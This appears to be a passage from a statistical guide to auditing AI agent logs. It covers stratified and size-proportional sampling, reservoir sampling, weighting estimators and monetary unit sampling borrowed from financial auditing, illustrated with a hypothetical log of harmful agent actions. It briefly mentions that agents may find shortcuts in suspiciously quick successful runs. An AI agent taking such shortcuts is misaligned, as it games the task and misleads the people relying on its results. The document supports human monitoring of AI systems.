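Dubois and colleagues give the most detailed practical advice for AI logs in their guide *Seven Simple Steps*. They recommend reading some transcripts (the full records of single runs or conversations), chosen randomly or strategically, before building any automated detector. One strategy is to sample both short and long transcripts, because behaviour may differ a lot between them. When a test has already scored the runs, they suggest drawing from each score category, and also looking at extreme scores, near misses and tasks whose results varied between attempts.

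For agents, they add runs that hit a token limit, met a tool error or came close to the maximum number of steps. They also suggest successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. A company's log usually has no pass or fail scores, but its errors, limits and step counts can define groups before anyone reads an entry.

Oversampling rare but critical categories, as the guide advises, is a form of unequal allocation and requires the weighting described above. Dubois and colleagues don't give a formula for how much to oversample. They describe this kind of reading as exploratory and say it can't replace a systematic statistical analysis.

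The paper recommends stratified sampling more formally for checking an automated detector. The sample should cover each of the detector's categories and its uncertain cases. If the detector reports only what it flags, people should also review a sample of what it didn't flag. The paper's example used hand labels for about a quarter of the dataset, but the paper lists the right sample size for such checks as an open question.

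### Guessing the rates

Neyman allocation needs the standard deviations, which depend on the harm rates the audit is supposed to discover. Rough guesses are often good enough, because the formula uses roughly the square root of the rate. Suppose reads are harmful ten times as often as the company guessed, 0.1% instead of 0.01%. The allocation based on the wrong guess then has a standard error of about 166, which is 13% higher than the 148 of the best allocation. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* likewise proves that there is a flat region around the best compromise between proportional and Neyman allocation.

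A small pilot audit can produce a worse allocation than the guesses it replaces. If a pilot inspects ten actions from each group in the example log, there is a 52% chance that it finds no harm at all. Every estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula cannot divide the remaining audits among the groups. If the pilot finds only one harmful action, and it is a production change, the formula assigns all the remaining audits to production changes.

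Morikawa and colleagues measured how much error this adds. In an artificial population with error rates from 2% to 35%, allocation from a small pilot had between 4 and 38 times the squared error of an allocation based on the true standard deviations, while equal allocation had at most 1.5 times as much. They found the same pattern when they estimated a classifier's error rate on real online comments. Their own method draws a plausible standard deviation for each group at every step. The range it draws from is wide when the group has had few audits, so a group with an unlucky start can still get more. The method's squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal, but the errors in these tests were far more common than harm in the example log.

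Choi and colleagues use a simpler safeguard, adding 0.5 to the number of cases found in the pilot and 1 to the number of audits. Ten clean audits then give an estimated rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%, instead of zero. This avoids the breakdown, but if all four pilots are clean, every group gets the same estimated rate and the remaining audits are divided in proportion to group size. In the example log, that is little better than the blind draw. It is safer to use results from earlier weeks and set a minimum number of audits for every group than to rely on a tiny pilot. Morikawa and colleagues recommend such minimums because a formula designed only for estimating the overall average can assign too few audits to small groups that matter for safety.

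The auditor also has to fix the allocation before the main audit begins. *CleanScore* (2026), which proposes a way of auditing AI benchmarks, allows an allocation based on observed variation only if the auditor sets it from pilot data. Even then, simply pooling the pilot with the later audits can bias the estimate, because the pilot's findings determined how many later audits each group received. Choi and colleagues avoid this bias by counting the pilot's findings as they are and estimating the rest of each group from the later sample alone.

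### Actions in the wrong group

Choosing group boundaries takes judgement, and the choice affects how well the method works. In the example log, all file edits form one group. Suppose 500 of the 18,000 edits touch login or payment code, and these include 10 of the 18 harmful edits. If the company makes these 500 a separate group, Neyman allocation for the number of harmful actions assigns them 24 audits instead of about 5, and the overall standard error falls from 70 to 65. If harm is no more common in login and payment code than elsewhere, the split does not reduce the standard error.

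Tool names can be misleading too. A general command-line tool can list a folder or delete a database, and the log may record both under the same name. Grouping by tool name still does not bias the estimate, as long as sampling within each group is random and the group sizes are correct. Choi and colleagues found that models were often badly overconfident, yet groups based on their stated confidence still gave valid estimates for the same reason.

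Misplaced actions can make the estimate very unstable, though. Suppose a harmful production change is logged as a read, and the company uses the allocation for impact. The chance of inspecting it is 24/80,000, or about 1 in 3,300, so the estimate almost always misses its impact of 1,000. If the staff do draw it, its weight of about 3,300 adds 3.3 million to an estimate that should be around 6,000. They can't correct this afterwards by giving it the weight of a production change, because the weight has to reflect its actual chance of being selected.

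Statistics Canada advises survey designers to allow for expected misclassification when they set sample sizes, because otherwise the estimates will be less precise than planned. For an agent log, a simple precaution is to put general-purpose tools in their own group and sample that group more heavily than read actions.

### A few groups or a graded measure

Dividing the log into more groups can describe it better, but each group needs its own audits. Four kinds of action, three permission levels and two environments make 24 groups, so a company with 500 audits would have about 21 for each. Wesołowski and colleagues mention that the German census of 2011 used more than 20,000 groups, but 500 audits are enough for perhaps a dozen. Alternatively, the company can give every action its own size measure and make its chance of selection proportional to that measure.

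A few groups are preferable to individual scores when the auditor trusts broad distinctions between actions but not fine ones. Most engineers would agree that a production change can do more damage than a read, but few could defend scoring one email at 40 and another at 60. Groups also suit a company that must report a harm rate for each kind of action or wants to guarantee a minimum number of audits for each.

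Groups work less well when actions in the same group differ widely in a way the log records reliably. If agents make payments from $5 to $50,000, a single group for payments gives the smallest payment the same chance of inspection as the largest. Dividing payments into four or five bands by amount would mostly fix this, although a payment of $9,999 could still have a much lower chance of inspection than one of $10,000 if a new band starts there.

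## Sampling with probability proportional to size

In *sampling with probability proportional to size*, or PPS sampling, an action with twice the size measure has twice the chance of selection, so the chance doesn't jump between bands. Tillé and Wilhelm (2016) note in *Probability Sampling Designs* that business surveys generally select firms roughly in proportion to their number of employees. Financial auditors use the same idea in monetary unit sampling, where an item's size is its value in the books.

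Penn State's online course *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives the example of estimating the number of job openings in a city. Most firms are small, so a simple random sample contains mostly small firms, but the total depends heavily on the large ones. Similarly, a simple random sample of an agent's actions is likely to include few production changes, even though they matter heavily to the audit.

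### Sizes, the interval and certainty selections

The inclusion probability of action *k* is:

πₖ = n × xₖ / X

To apply the formula, the auditor gives each action *k* a size xₖ, adds up all the sizes in the log to get X, and divides X by the number of audits, *n*. The result, X/n, is the *interval*. Each action's inclusion probability is its size divided by the interval.

With the potential impacts in the example log as sizes, the total is 365,000 and the interval is 365,000/500, or 730. A read then has a probability of 1/730 and a message 50/730. A production change would have 1,000/730, or 1.37, but a probability can't exceed 1. The auditor sets any such probability to 1 and recomputes the others, as with groups that are too small for their Neyman allocation. *Exponential inequalities for sampling designs* (2020) gives this rule.

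All 100 production changes therefore become certainty selections. That leaves 400 audits for the other 99,900 actions, whose sizes add up to 265,000, so the new interval is 662.5. The largest remaining size is 50, so one round is enough. An action of size 700 would have required a second round, because it is smaller than the first interval but larger than the new one.

| Kind of action | Size of each | Inclusion probability | Weight | Audits, on average | Audits under the blind draw |
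|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 1 | 0.0015 | 662.5 | 120.8 | 400 |
| File edit | 5 | 0.0075 | 132.5 | 135.8 | 90 |
| Outbound message | 50 | 0.0755 | 13.25 | 143.4 | 9.5 |
| Production change | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.5 |

After capping probabilities at 1, the auditor has to recompute the interval, or some of the budget goes unused. *Multi-Objective Weighted Sampling* (Cohen, 2015) gives an example with ten items and a target of three selections, where one item is so large that its probability has to be capped, and the expected sample is only 2.29 items. In the example log, capping without recomputing would give about 463 audits instead of 500.

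Every sampled action, except those selected with certainty, represents the same amount of potential impact. A sampled read stands for 662.5 reads of size 1, and a sampled message stands for 13.25 messages of size 50, so each represents a total size of 662.5. *On the variance of subset sum estimation* gives the rule that each sampled item counts as its own size or the interval, whichever is larger.

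### Systematic selection

An auditor can draw a sample with these probabilities in several ways, the simplest of which is *systematic selection*. The auditor lists the 99,900 actions and gives each one a segment of a number line whose length equals its size. If the reads come first, they occupy the line from 0 to 80,000, followed by the edits from 80,000 to 170,000 and the messages from 170,000 to 265,000.

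The auditor then picks a random starting point between 0 and 662.5 and moves along the line in steps of 662.5, selecting each action whose stretch contains a point. If the start is 200.4, the next points are 862.9 and 1,525.4, so the first three selections are reads 201, 863 and 1,526. The 122nd point is the first to land on an edit, and it selects the 73rd edit on the list. After 400 points, the sample contains 121 reads, 136 edits and 143 messages. Each message covers 50 units of the line, so a point lands on it with probability 50/662.5, as intended.

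If the auditor leaves the production changes in the list and uses steps of 730, every production change gets one point and 37% of them get a second, so about 37 of the 500 selections in the example log would be repeats. *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, from the documentation for the statistics package SAS, mentions that this method can select a unit more than once.

The order of the list also affects the sample. As SAS explains, the equal steps spread the sample along the list, so sorting by kind of action works like a mild form of stratification. Sorting by time would spread the audits over the week. *Simulation-based randomized systematic PPS sampling under substitution of units* (Thompson and Wu, 2008) describes a version that shuffles the list first and calls it the simplest PPS method to carry out for any fixed sample size.

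Without shuffling, many pairs of actions can never enter the sample together. For example, two consecutive messages cover only 100 units of the line, and the selection points are 662.5 units apart, so they cannot land on both. The estimate of the total is still valid, but the usual formulas for estimating its error from the sample require every pair to have some chance of selection. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) singles out systematic sampling as an exception to this condition.

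An auditor should also be careful about replacing a selected action, such as one with an incomplete record, because substitution changes the inclusion probabilities. Thompson and Wu studied this problem in a survey of smokers in China, where some selected city districts refused to take part and the survey team drew substitutes. In a test with 20 districts and a sample of ten, they assumed that three large districts refused. One of the remaining large districts then had a true inclusion probability of about 0.81, but simply removing the refusers and recalculating gave 0.89. For the smallest district, the true value was 0.32 and the recalculated value was 0.28. They solved the problem by simulating the whole procedure, including substitutions, a million times and counting how often each district was selected.

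### Poisson sampling

In *Poisson sampling*, a computer draws a separate random number between 0 and 1 for each action and selects the action if the number is below the action's inclusion probability. The selections are independent, so the probability that two given actions both enter the sample is the product of their inclusion probabilities. If the auditor has fixed the interval in advance, the logging software can select actions as it records them.

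The drawback is that the number of audits varies. In the example log it averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 20, so in most weeks the staff would have between 460 and 540 actions to inspect. With a fixed interval, the number of audits also grows with the log. If the agents took 20% more actions of every kind the following week, an interval of 662.5 would produce about 600 audits.

Statisticians have developed several dozen methods that give both a fixed sample size and unequal probabilities. Tillé and Wilhelm discuss one called *conditional Poisson sampling*, which makes the sample as random as those two requirements allow, but they say it is not simple to implement. For agent logs, a shuffled systematic sample is usually good enough.

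### Sampling a log as it arrives

Systematic selection needs the total size of the log, which nobody knows until the week is over. *Weighted reservoir sampling* avoids this by keeping a running sample of fixed size, the reservoir, while the actions arrive. For each action, the computer draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates a key:

key = −ln(U) / size

The reservoir holds the *m* actions with the smallest keys so far. A new action enters only if its key is smaller than the largest key in the reservoir, and it replaces the action with that largest key. The computer never has to store the rest of the log.

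The method favours large sizes because −ln(U) averages 1, so a read's key averages 1 and a message's key averages 1/50. For any two actions, the chance that the first has the smaller key is its size divided by the sum of both sizes, so a message's key is smaller than a read's with probability 50/51, or 98%. Dobi and colleagues use this method at Pinterest, where a day's views can involve tens of millions of pieces of content.

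The resulting probabilities are not exactly proportional to size. *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams* (Efraimidis, 2010) gives the example of selecting two of four items with sizes 1, 1, 1 and 2. Proportional probabilities would be 0.4 for each small item and 0.8 for the large one, but the keys give 0.433 and 0.7. If the large item has size 4, it should be selected with certainty, but it enters the sample only 86% of the time.

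This flaw would be serious for the example log. If the auditor ran all 100,000 actions through a reservoir of 500, each production change would have only about an 80% chance of selection, and the staff would miss around 20 of them every week. The auditor should send production changes straight to the staff and use a reservoir of 400 for everything else. The distortion is then small, with about 140 messages in the sample instead of 143.

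If the auditor can't tell in advance which actions will be certainty selections, Chao's older method, which Efraimidis also describes, handles them automatically. It gives each new action the inclusion probability appropriate to the log so far and, if the action is selected, removes a random member of the reservoir. An oversized action can't be removed until the log has grown enough for its inclusion probability to fall below 1.

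To weight a sample drawn with keys, the auditor needs each action's inclusion probability. Cohen's solution is to store the (m + 1)th smallest key as a threshold *t* and use 1 − exp(−size × *t*) as the probability, which gives an unbiased estimate. In the example log, *t* would be about 0.0015.

Dobi and colleagues also give a shortcut for small samples, which is to divide the action's size by the total size. This gives the chance of selection in a single draw, so the auditor must multiply it by the number of audits. With 400 audits, skipping this step would make every estimated total 400 times too large. The error doesn't affect Pinterest's main figure, because that figure is a ratio of two estimates and the missing factor cancels.

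A company whose agents run on several servers can keep a reservoir on each one and merge them by keeping the actions with the smallest keys overall. But later entries can push an action out of a reservoir until the week's log is complete, so auditors who start reading on Monday may inspect actions that don't end up in the sample. Keeping a separate reservoir for each day shortens the wait.

### Estimating totals from an unequal sample

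A PPS sample contains far too many messages and production changes to represent the log as it stands. In the example, 20% of the audits are on production changes, which make up 0.1% of the actions. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* corrects for this by dividing each result by the inclusion probability:

estimated total = sum over the sampled actions of yₖ / πₖ

Here yₖ is what the auditor measures on action *k*. To count harmful actions, it is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. To estimate impact, it is the damage the action did. Suppose the staff find a harmful production change, a harmful message and a harmful edit, each of which did its full potential damage. They estimate 1 + 13.25 + 132.5, or about 147 harmful actions, with an impact of 1,000 + 662.5 + 662.5, or 2,325. (Tillé and Wilhelm add Narain's name to the estimator because he published it in 1951, a year before Horvitz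 and Thompson.)

The weighting removes the bias because each action contributes its true value on average. Action k has probability πₖ of entering the sample. If it enters, it adds yₖ/πₖ to the estimate, and otherwise it adds nothing. Its average contribution is therefore πₖ × yₖ/πₖ = yₖ, and these averages sum to the true total over the whole log. This holds for any sizes, even badly chosen ones, as long as every action has a nonzero inclusion probability.

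The same weights work for any part of the log. To estimate the harm done by one team's agents, the auditor adds up yₖ/πₖ for that team's sampled actions only. Dobi and colleagues draw one sample a day and break it down by country, age of content and other categories without sampling again.

The *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator* is for sampling with replacement, where the auditor makes *n* separate draws and can select the same action more than once:

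estimated total = (1/n) × sum over the draws of yᵢ / pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance of selecting the action on a single draw, which is its size divided by the total size. Each draw gives its own estimate of the total, and the formula averages them. Penn State illustrates this with palm trees on 100 islands covering 100 square miles. Four draws select an island of one square mile with 14 trees, an island of two square miles with 25, and an island of five square miles with 50, which is drawn twice. The four estimates are 1,400, 1,250, 1,000 and 1,000, which average 1,162.5 trees, with an estimated standard error of about 99. The estimates are close together because the number of trees is roughly proportional to the area.

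Drawing with replacement makes the formulas easier but wastes draws when the same unit is selected twice. Another example in the course has three farms that produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, with draw probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Over all possible pairs of draws, both estimators average the true total of 42. The variance is 34.67 for Hansen–Hurwitz and 146.46 for Horvitz–Thompson, which does worse because a repeated farm leaves only one farm in the sample. If the two farms must be different, the inclusion probabilities become 0.6, 0.4 and 1, and the Horvitz–Thompson variance falls to 2.67.

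This hardly matters in a large log. If the auditor drew the 400 actions with replacement, only about six draws would repeat an earlier one.

### How large the error is

Under Poisson sampling, the variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate has a simple form:

variance = sum over all actions in the log of yₖ² × (1 − πₖ) / πₖ

Each action is selected independently, so the variance of the estimate is a sum with one term per action. The term is zero for harmless actions, because yₖ is zero, and for certainty selections, because 1 − πₖ is zero. Only harmful actions that the audit might miss contribute to the variance. It can become very large if one of them has a tiny inclusion probability, a danger that the statistician Debabrata Basu illustrated with a fable about weighing elephants.

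If the harm rates guessed earlier are right, the log contains 50 harmful actions with a total impact of 6,048. The formula gives a standard error of 89 for the estimated number of harmful actions and about 800 for their estimated total impact. On average, the staff find 6.6 harmful actions a week, including all five harmful production changes.

These results are almost the same as those of equal allocation, which had standard errors of 86 and 830. This is partly a coincidence of the example, in which each kind of action has a similar total impact and so gets a similar number of audits under PPS sampling. All actions of one kind also have the same size, so PPS sampling has no further benefit within a kind.

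PPS sampling helps much more when sizes vary within a group. Suppose 190 of the 1,900 messages go to large mailing lists and have a potential impact of 410 each, and the other 1,710 have a potential impact of 10 each. The total is still 95,000, so messages still get about 143 audits. If every message has the same chance of selection, the standard error of the messages' harmful impact is about 1,980. With PPS sampling it is about 560, because a mailing-list message has a 62% chance of inspection instead of 7.5%.

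The auditor has to estimate the variance from the sample. For Poisson sampling, the estimate is the sum of yₖ² × (1 − πₖ)/πₖ² over the sampled actions. For a sample of fixed size, the general Horvitz–Thompson variance formula can give a negative estimate. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) recommends the Sen–Yates–Grundy formula instead, which is valid only when the sample size is fixed.

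Even a valid formula can mislead when harm is rare. In about 19% of weeks, the only harmful actions the staff would find are the five production changes. They would then estimate the impact at 5,000 and its standard error at zero, although the log contains another 1,048 units of harmful impact. Pooling several weeks makes this much less likely.

### When the estimate has no error

PPS sampling has an ideal case in which the estimate is exactly right every time. Suppose that the quantity measured is exactly proportional to size, so that yₖ = c × xₖ for some constant *c*, and that the sample size is fixed at *n*. Because πₖ = n × xₖ/X, every action has the same ratio:

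yₖ / πₖ = (c × xₖ) / (n × xₖ / X) = c × X / n

The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is the sum of *n* of these equal ratios, which is c × X. This is also the true total, because the yₖ add up to *c* times the sum of the sizes. Every sample of *n* actions therefore gives the true total, so there is no sampling error. If some actions are selected with certainty, the auditor knows their total exactly, and the proof applies to the rest.

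The total potential impact in the example log can be estimated this way. Any sample of 400 actions from outside the production changes gives an estimate of 400 × 662.5, or 265,000, for that part of the log. Adding 100 × 1,000 for the production changes gives the correct total of 365,000.

The fixed sample size is essential because under Poisson sampling, the staff might select 380 actions one week and 420 the next, and the estimate would vary with the number of audits. The estimate's standard error would be about 13,000, even though size is exactly proportional to the quantity measured.

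Tillé and Wilhelm give a formula for the variance of any fixed-size design that also shows what happens away from the ideal:

variance = sum over all pairs of actions of (πₖπₗ − πₖₗ) × (yₖ/πₖ − yₗ/πₗ)²

Here πₖₗ is the chance that actions *k* and *l* both enter the sample, and the sum counts each pair once. If all the ratios y/π are equal, every squared difference is zero, and the error usually grows as the ratios differ more. A good size measure therefore makes these ratios as similar as possible, which matters more than whether it captures general importance.

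### Why harmless actions keep the ideal out of reach

Penn State calls exact proportionality a "special and unrealistic case", and agent logs are especially far from it. An island's area predicts its number of palm trees fairly well because every island has some trees. But nearly every action in a log does no harm, whatever its potential impact. In the example log, a harmful message and a harmless one both have size 50, but their actual impacts are 50 and zero. About 493 of the 500 audited actions would be harmless.

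No size measure known before the audit can fix this, because equal ratios would require giving the harmless actions a size of zero, and the auditor doesn't yet know which actions are harmless. Thompson and Wu say the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is extremely efficient when size and the quantity measured are highly correlated. In the example log, the correlation between potential and actual impact is only about 0.1 outside the production changes.

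The estimate therefore moves in large steps. The five harmful production changes contribute 5,000, and each harmful action found among the other 400 audits adds 662.5. The staff could report 5,000, 5,662.5, 6,325 or a higher value in the same sequence, but never the true value of 6,048.

The error depends mainly on how many harmful actions the audit is likely to find. Cohen proves that the relative error for any part of the data is at most 1/√(k × q), where *k* is the expected number of selections and *q* is that part's share of the total size. The harmful actions outside production account for 1,048 of the 265,000 units, or 0.4%, so the staff can expect to find about 1.6 of them in 400 audits. The bound is 80%, and the actual relative error is 77%. To reduce the error to about 20%, the staff would need to find about 25 harmful actions, which would take 16 weeks of pooled audits.

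PPS sampling is still worthwhile because it concentrates audits on the actions that would do the most damage if they were harmful. It reduces the standard error for impact from 31,700 under simple random sampling to about 800. Part of that reduction comes from inspecting every production change, which would remove the largest source of error under any design.

As with allocation to groups, the best probabilities depend on what the auditor wants to estimate. The online textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* says that surveys with several purposes generally use stratification instead for this reason. An auditor with two size measures can also use Cohen's method, which applies the same random number to an action under both measures and selects the action if it qualifies under either. In her small example with three measures, separate samples would need 8.29 selections on average, while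 the combined sample needs 4.68 because the same items often qualify under more than one measure.

### The ratio estimator

The weights in a sample should add up to roughly the number of actions in the log, but they rarely match it exactly. Suppose Poisson sampling selects 140 reads instead of the expected 121, along with 136 edits, 143 messages and the 100 production changes. The weights then add up to about 112,800, which is 13% more than the actual number of actions.

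The *Hájek estimator* corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights, which *Inference with weights* (2025) identifies as its difference from the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimated average = (sum of yₖ/πₖ) / (sum of 1/πₖ)

Suppose the staff check whether each action has a complete record, and every sampled action does. Dividing the Horvitz–Thompson total by 100,000 would give a share of 112.8%, which is impossible. The Hájek estimate is 100%. It is biased because its numerator and denominator both vary from sample to sample, but the bias is small in large samples.

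The correction works well for properties that many actions share, but does little to improve estimates of rare harm. If the staff find two harmful messages that week, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 26.5 harmful actions. The Hájek estimate is lower, at 23.5, because the sample contained a surplus of harmless reads, but that surplus is not evidence of how many messages are harmful.

Pinterest's share of violating views is also a ratio. When the logs give the exact total number of views, Dobi and colleagues estimate only the number of violating ones. An auditor can do the same for the share of potential impact that was harmful. Outside the production changes, the known total is 265,000, so two harmful actions in 400 audits give an estimate of 1,325/265,000, or 0.5%. This equals the share of those 400 audits that found harm, because each audit represents the same amount of potential impact.

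### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise when the quantity measured has nothing to do with size. The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of the loss, the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of audits if all the weights are equal. For two audits with weights of 1 and 3, it is (1 + 3)²/(1² + 3²) = 16/10, or 1.6.

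In the PPS sample from the example log, the weights add up to about 100,000 and their squares to about 55.4 million. The effective sample size is 100,000²/55.4 million, or about 180. If the staff wanted to know what share of all actions took place at night, and night work was equally common among all kinds of action, their 500 audits would be about as informative as 180 audits of randomly chosen actions. The 121 reads cause most of the loss, because they represent 80,000 actions.

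For harm, the same figure is too pessimistic. The standard error for the number of harmful actions would be about 167 with 180 random audits, but it is 89 with the PPS sample because harm is more common among actions with large sizes. Kish's formula doesn't account for this because it uses only the weights.

Dobi and colleagues adapt the formula to their own measure by multiplying each item's weight by its number of views before squaring. To measure harmful impact, an auditor would instead multiply each weight by the action's potential impact. This product is 662.5 for every action outside the production changes, so the effective sample size for that part of the log is the full 400. Pinterest shows the effective sample size on its dashboards, next to the width of the confidence interval and the share of sampled items that broke the rules.

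## Book value as the size measure in financial auditing

Somebody had to make up the potential impacts in the example log. Financial auditors don't have this problem, because every invoice, customer balance and stock item in a company's accounts already has a recorded amount, called its *book value*. In *monetary unit sampling*, the auditor treats each recorded dollar as a sampling unit.

Suppose a company has recorded $1,000,000 in unpaid customer invoices, and the auditor can make 100 selections. The auditor lists the invoices, counts through their dollars, and picks one dollar in every $10,000. A dollar can't be checked on its own, so the auditor checks the whole invoice that contains it. An invoice for $4,000 therefore has a 40% chance of selection, one for $400 has a 4% chance, and one for $10,000 or more is certain to be selected. This is PPS sampling with book value as the size measure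 and an interval of $10,000.

### Guilders, dollars and clean samples

The idea appeared in the Netherlands and the United States at about the same time. Van Heerden published it in a Dutch accountancy journal, in *Steekproeven als middel van accountantscontrole* (1961). *De methoden van De Wolff en Van Heerden* (Kriens, 1963) compares it with a rival method, in which the auditor checks all the large entries in a register and samples the small ones. Van Heerden instead treated a register totalling B guilders as a population of B guilders and drew guilders at random. *Het verdelen van steekproeven over subpopulaties bij accountantscontroles* (Kriens, 1968) reports that Van Heerden set the sample size as in discovery sampling, but for a share of the guilders rather than a share of the entries.

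*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a report by a panel of the US National Research Council, describes the work done in the United States. Kenneth Stringer began working on statistical sampling for the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells in the late 1950s. He developed his method with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University and presented it to statisticians in 1963. Van Heerden's work was slow to reach American accountants.

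Stringer was mainly concerned with samples that contain no errors, which are common in accounting. Horgan (1994), in *Monetary-unit sampling*, calculates that if 1% of items are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of containing none of them. The estimated error and its standard error are then both zero, so the estimate appears perfectly certain. An auditor could instead estimate the correct total from the average correct amount in the sample, but then error-free samples give different answers depending on the sizes of the invoices they contain. Stringer thought that all error-free samples should lead to the same conclusion.

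Ordinary confidence intervals also fail when the sample does contain a few errors. The National Academies panel reports tests by Neter and Loebbecke on real accounting data, with monetary unit samples of 100. In one population where 0.5% of the items were wrong, an interval that should have contained the true total 95.4% of the time did so only 17.5% of the time.

### What the auditing standards require

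US auditors of listed companies follow the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines *sampling risk* as the possibility that the auditor reaches a different conclusion from a sample than from checking everything. In tests of recorded amounts, the auditor can reach the wrong conclusion in two ways. *Incorrect acceptance* means approving a balance that contains a serious misstatement, and *incorrect rejection* means doubting a balance that is fine. The PCAOB treats incorrect rejection as a matter of efficiency because further checking would ordinarily correct the error. Incorrect acceptance is worse because it makes the audit ineffective.

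To plan a sample, the auditor sets a *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error the balance could contain without making the accounts materially wrong. The auditor then identifies the items for which any sampling risk would be unjustified and examines each one separately from the sample. The PCAOB's example is an item whose own misstatement could reach the tolerable amount. Every remaining item must have a chance of being selected. In the example log, production changes correspond to the items examined individually.

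ISA 530, the international standard, has similar rules. The AUASB's *ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2009), an Australian standard that conforms with it, allows monetary units as sampling units and notes that they direct effort towards larger items. Two of its other rules would be useful for agent logs. If the auditor can't check a selected item, for example because its documents are lost, the item counts as misstated. The auditor may dismiss an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work to show that the rest of the population is unaffected. A company that finds a harmful agent action and blames an unusual prompt should have to meet a similar test.

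Neither standard requires statistical sampling. Auditors may choose the sample by judgement, but then they can't calculate the sampling risk. Practice has varied widely. *A Comparison of Lahiri and Sieve Sampling with Traditional MUS Methods* (Horgan, 1998) cites a 1988 survey in which all twelve national accounting firms in the United States used monetary unit sampling to some degree. *Limitations and Application Possibilities of the Monetory Unit Audit Sampling Method* (Lakis and Masiulevičius, 2017) cites a 2007 survey in which only 5.3% of Lithuanian auditors used any statistical sampling.

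### From a sample to an upper bound

Suppose the auditor checks the 100 selections from the $1,000,000 of invoices and finds no errors. By the rule of three, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of the recorded dollars are wrong. A wrong dollar can be overstated by at most one dollar, so the total overstatement is at most about $30,000 (3% of $1,000,000). Multiplying the $10,000 interval by three gives the same limit.

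Suppose one selected invoice is recorded at $4,000 but should be $2,000. Its *taint* is the error divided by the book value, here 0.5. The invoice had a 40% chance of selection and so has a weight of 2.5, which turns its $2,000 error into an estimated total of $5,000. Multiplying the taint by $10,000 gives the same result. A $400 invoice that should be $200 would also add $5,000 to the estimate, because its smaller error has a larger weight.

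For an upper bound, the auditor also has to allow for errors outside the sample. The *Stringer bound* does this with limits from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. If a sample contains λ errors on average, the chance of no errors is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is 2.996. The chance of at most one is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ), which falls to 5% when λ is 4.744. The limits for larger error counts come from the same kind of calculation.

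| Errors found | 95% upper limit on the average number | Increase for the latest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.996 | |
| 1 | 4.744 | 1.748 |
| 2 | 6.296 | 1.552 |
| 3 | 7.754 | 1.458 |

If every error were a complete overstatement, the auditor would simply multiply the limit by the interval. Stringer's method takes partial errors into account by multiplying each increase by a taint, starting with the largest:

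upper bound = interval × (2.996 + 1.748 × t₁ + 1.552 × t₂ + 1.458 × t₃ + … )

With one taint of 0.5, the bound is $10,000 × (2.996 + 0.874), or about $38,700. If the documents for that invoice were missing and the auditor counted it as completely wrong, the bound would be about $47,400.

The auditor compares the bound with the tolerable misstatement, say $35,000. The clean sample then supports the recorded total, but the sample with one half-wrong invoice does not, even though the auditor has seen an error of only $2,000. In the second case, the auditor might check more invoices or ask the company to look for similar errors.

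It is safer to allow for some errors when choosing the sample size. Lakis and Masiulevičius give the usual formula:

sample size = recorded total × reliability factor / (tolerable misstatement − expected misstatement × expansion factor)

The *reliability factor* depends on the accepted risk of incorrect acceptance and is about 3 for a risk of 5%. With a tolerable misstatement of $30,000 and no expected errors, the formula gives 100 selections. If the auditor expects $10,000 of misstatement and uses an expansion factor of 1.6 to allow for the uncertainty that errors add, the sample grows to about 214.

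### How conservative the Stringer bound is

The first term of the formula, 2.996, is based on the assumption that every error outside the sample is a complete overstatement. This makes the bound safe but often much too high.

Horgan tested the 95% Stringer bound on customer balances from two real sets of accounts, of 3,711 and 586 balances. She created 30 test populations from them by varying how many balances were wrong and by how much, and drew 1,000 samples of 30, 60 and 100 selections from each. With systematic selection, the bound was at least as large as the true misstatement in 99.8% of samples from the first set and 99.6% from the second. The bound averaged 3.9 times the true misstatement in the first set and 3.0 times in the second.

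The bound was looser when errors were rarer. Horgan also tested two other bounds, and in the first set of accounts the three averaged about three times the true misstatement when 5.5% of balances were wrong, but over seven times when 1.8% were. Harmful actions in an agent log would probably be much rarer still, so most samples would contain few or no errors. The bound would then depend almost entirely on the number of audits and would hardly change if the agents became twice as safe.

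Statisticians have developed tighter bounds than the Stringer bound. The National Academies panel compares several for a sample of 100 with two taints, 0.40 and 0.25. For $1,000,000 of invoices, the estimated misstatement is $6,500 and the Stringer bound is $40,100. The *multinomial bound*, which looks for the worst mixture of taints compatible with the sample, is $31,500. The *moment bound*, which approximates the distribution of the estimate with a smooth curve, is about $24,000. If the sample is clean, the multinomial bound equals the Stringer bound, and the moment bound is very close to it. Bayesian methods can give a much lower bound for a clean sample, but only because the auditor supplies assumptions about how common and how large errors usually are.

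Nobody has fully explained why the Stringer bound works, and the panel couldn't find even an intuitive explanation in the auditing literature. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) reports that the bound fails at confidence levels below 50%, and that nobody had yet proved it achieves its stated confidence at higher levels. Auditors therefore rely on simulations with accounting data, but populations of agent actions could behave differently.

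*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) sets some limits on the total overstatement without statistics. The total is at least the errors already found, and the unchecked items can't be overstated by more than their book value. If an auditor has checked $200,000 of the $1,000,000 and found $2,000 of overstatement, the total must lie between $2,000 and $802,000. This range is too wide to be useful, but it narrows quickly when a few large items contain most of the money. If the auditor checks 20% of the items and they make up 90% of the value, the rest can add at most $100,000. The paper combines these limits with statistical ones that remain valid after each new item is checked, so the auditor can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough.

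### Why book value works

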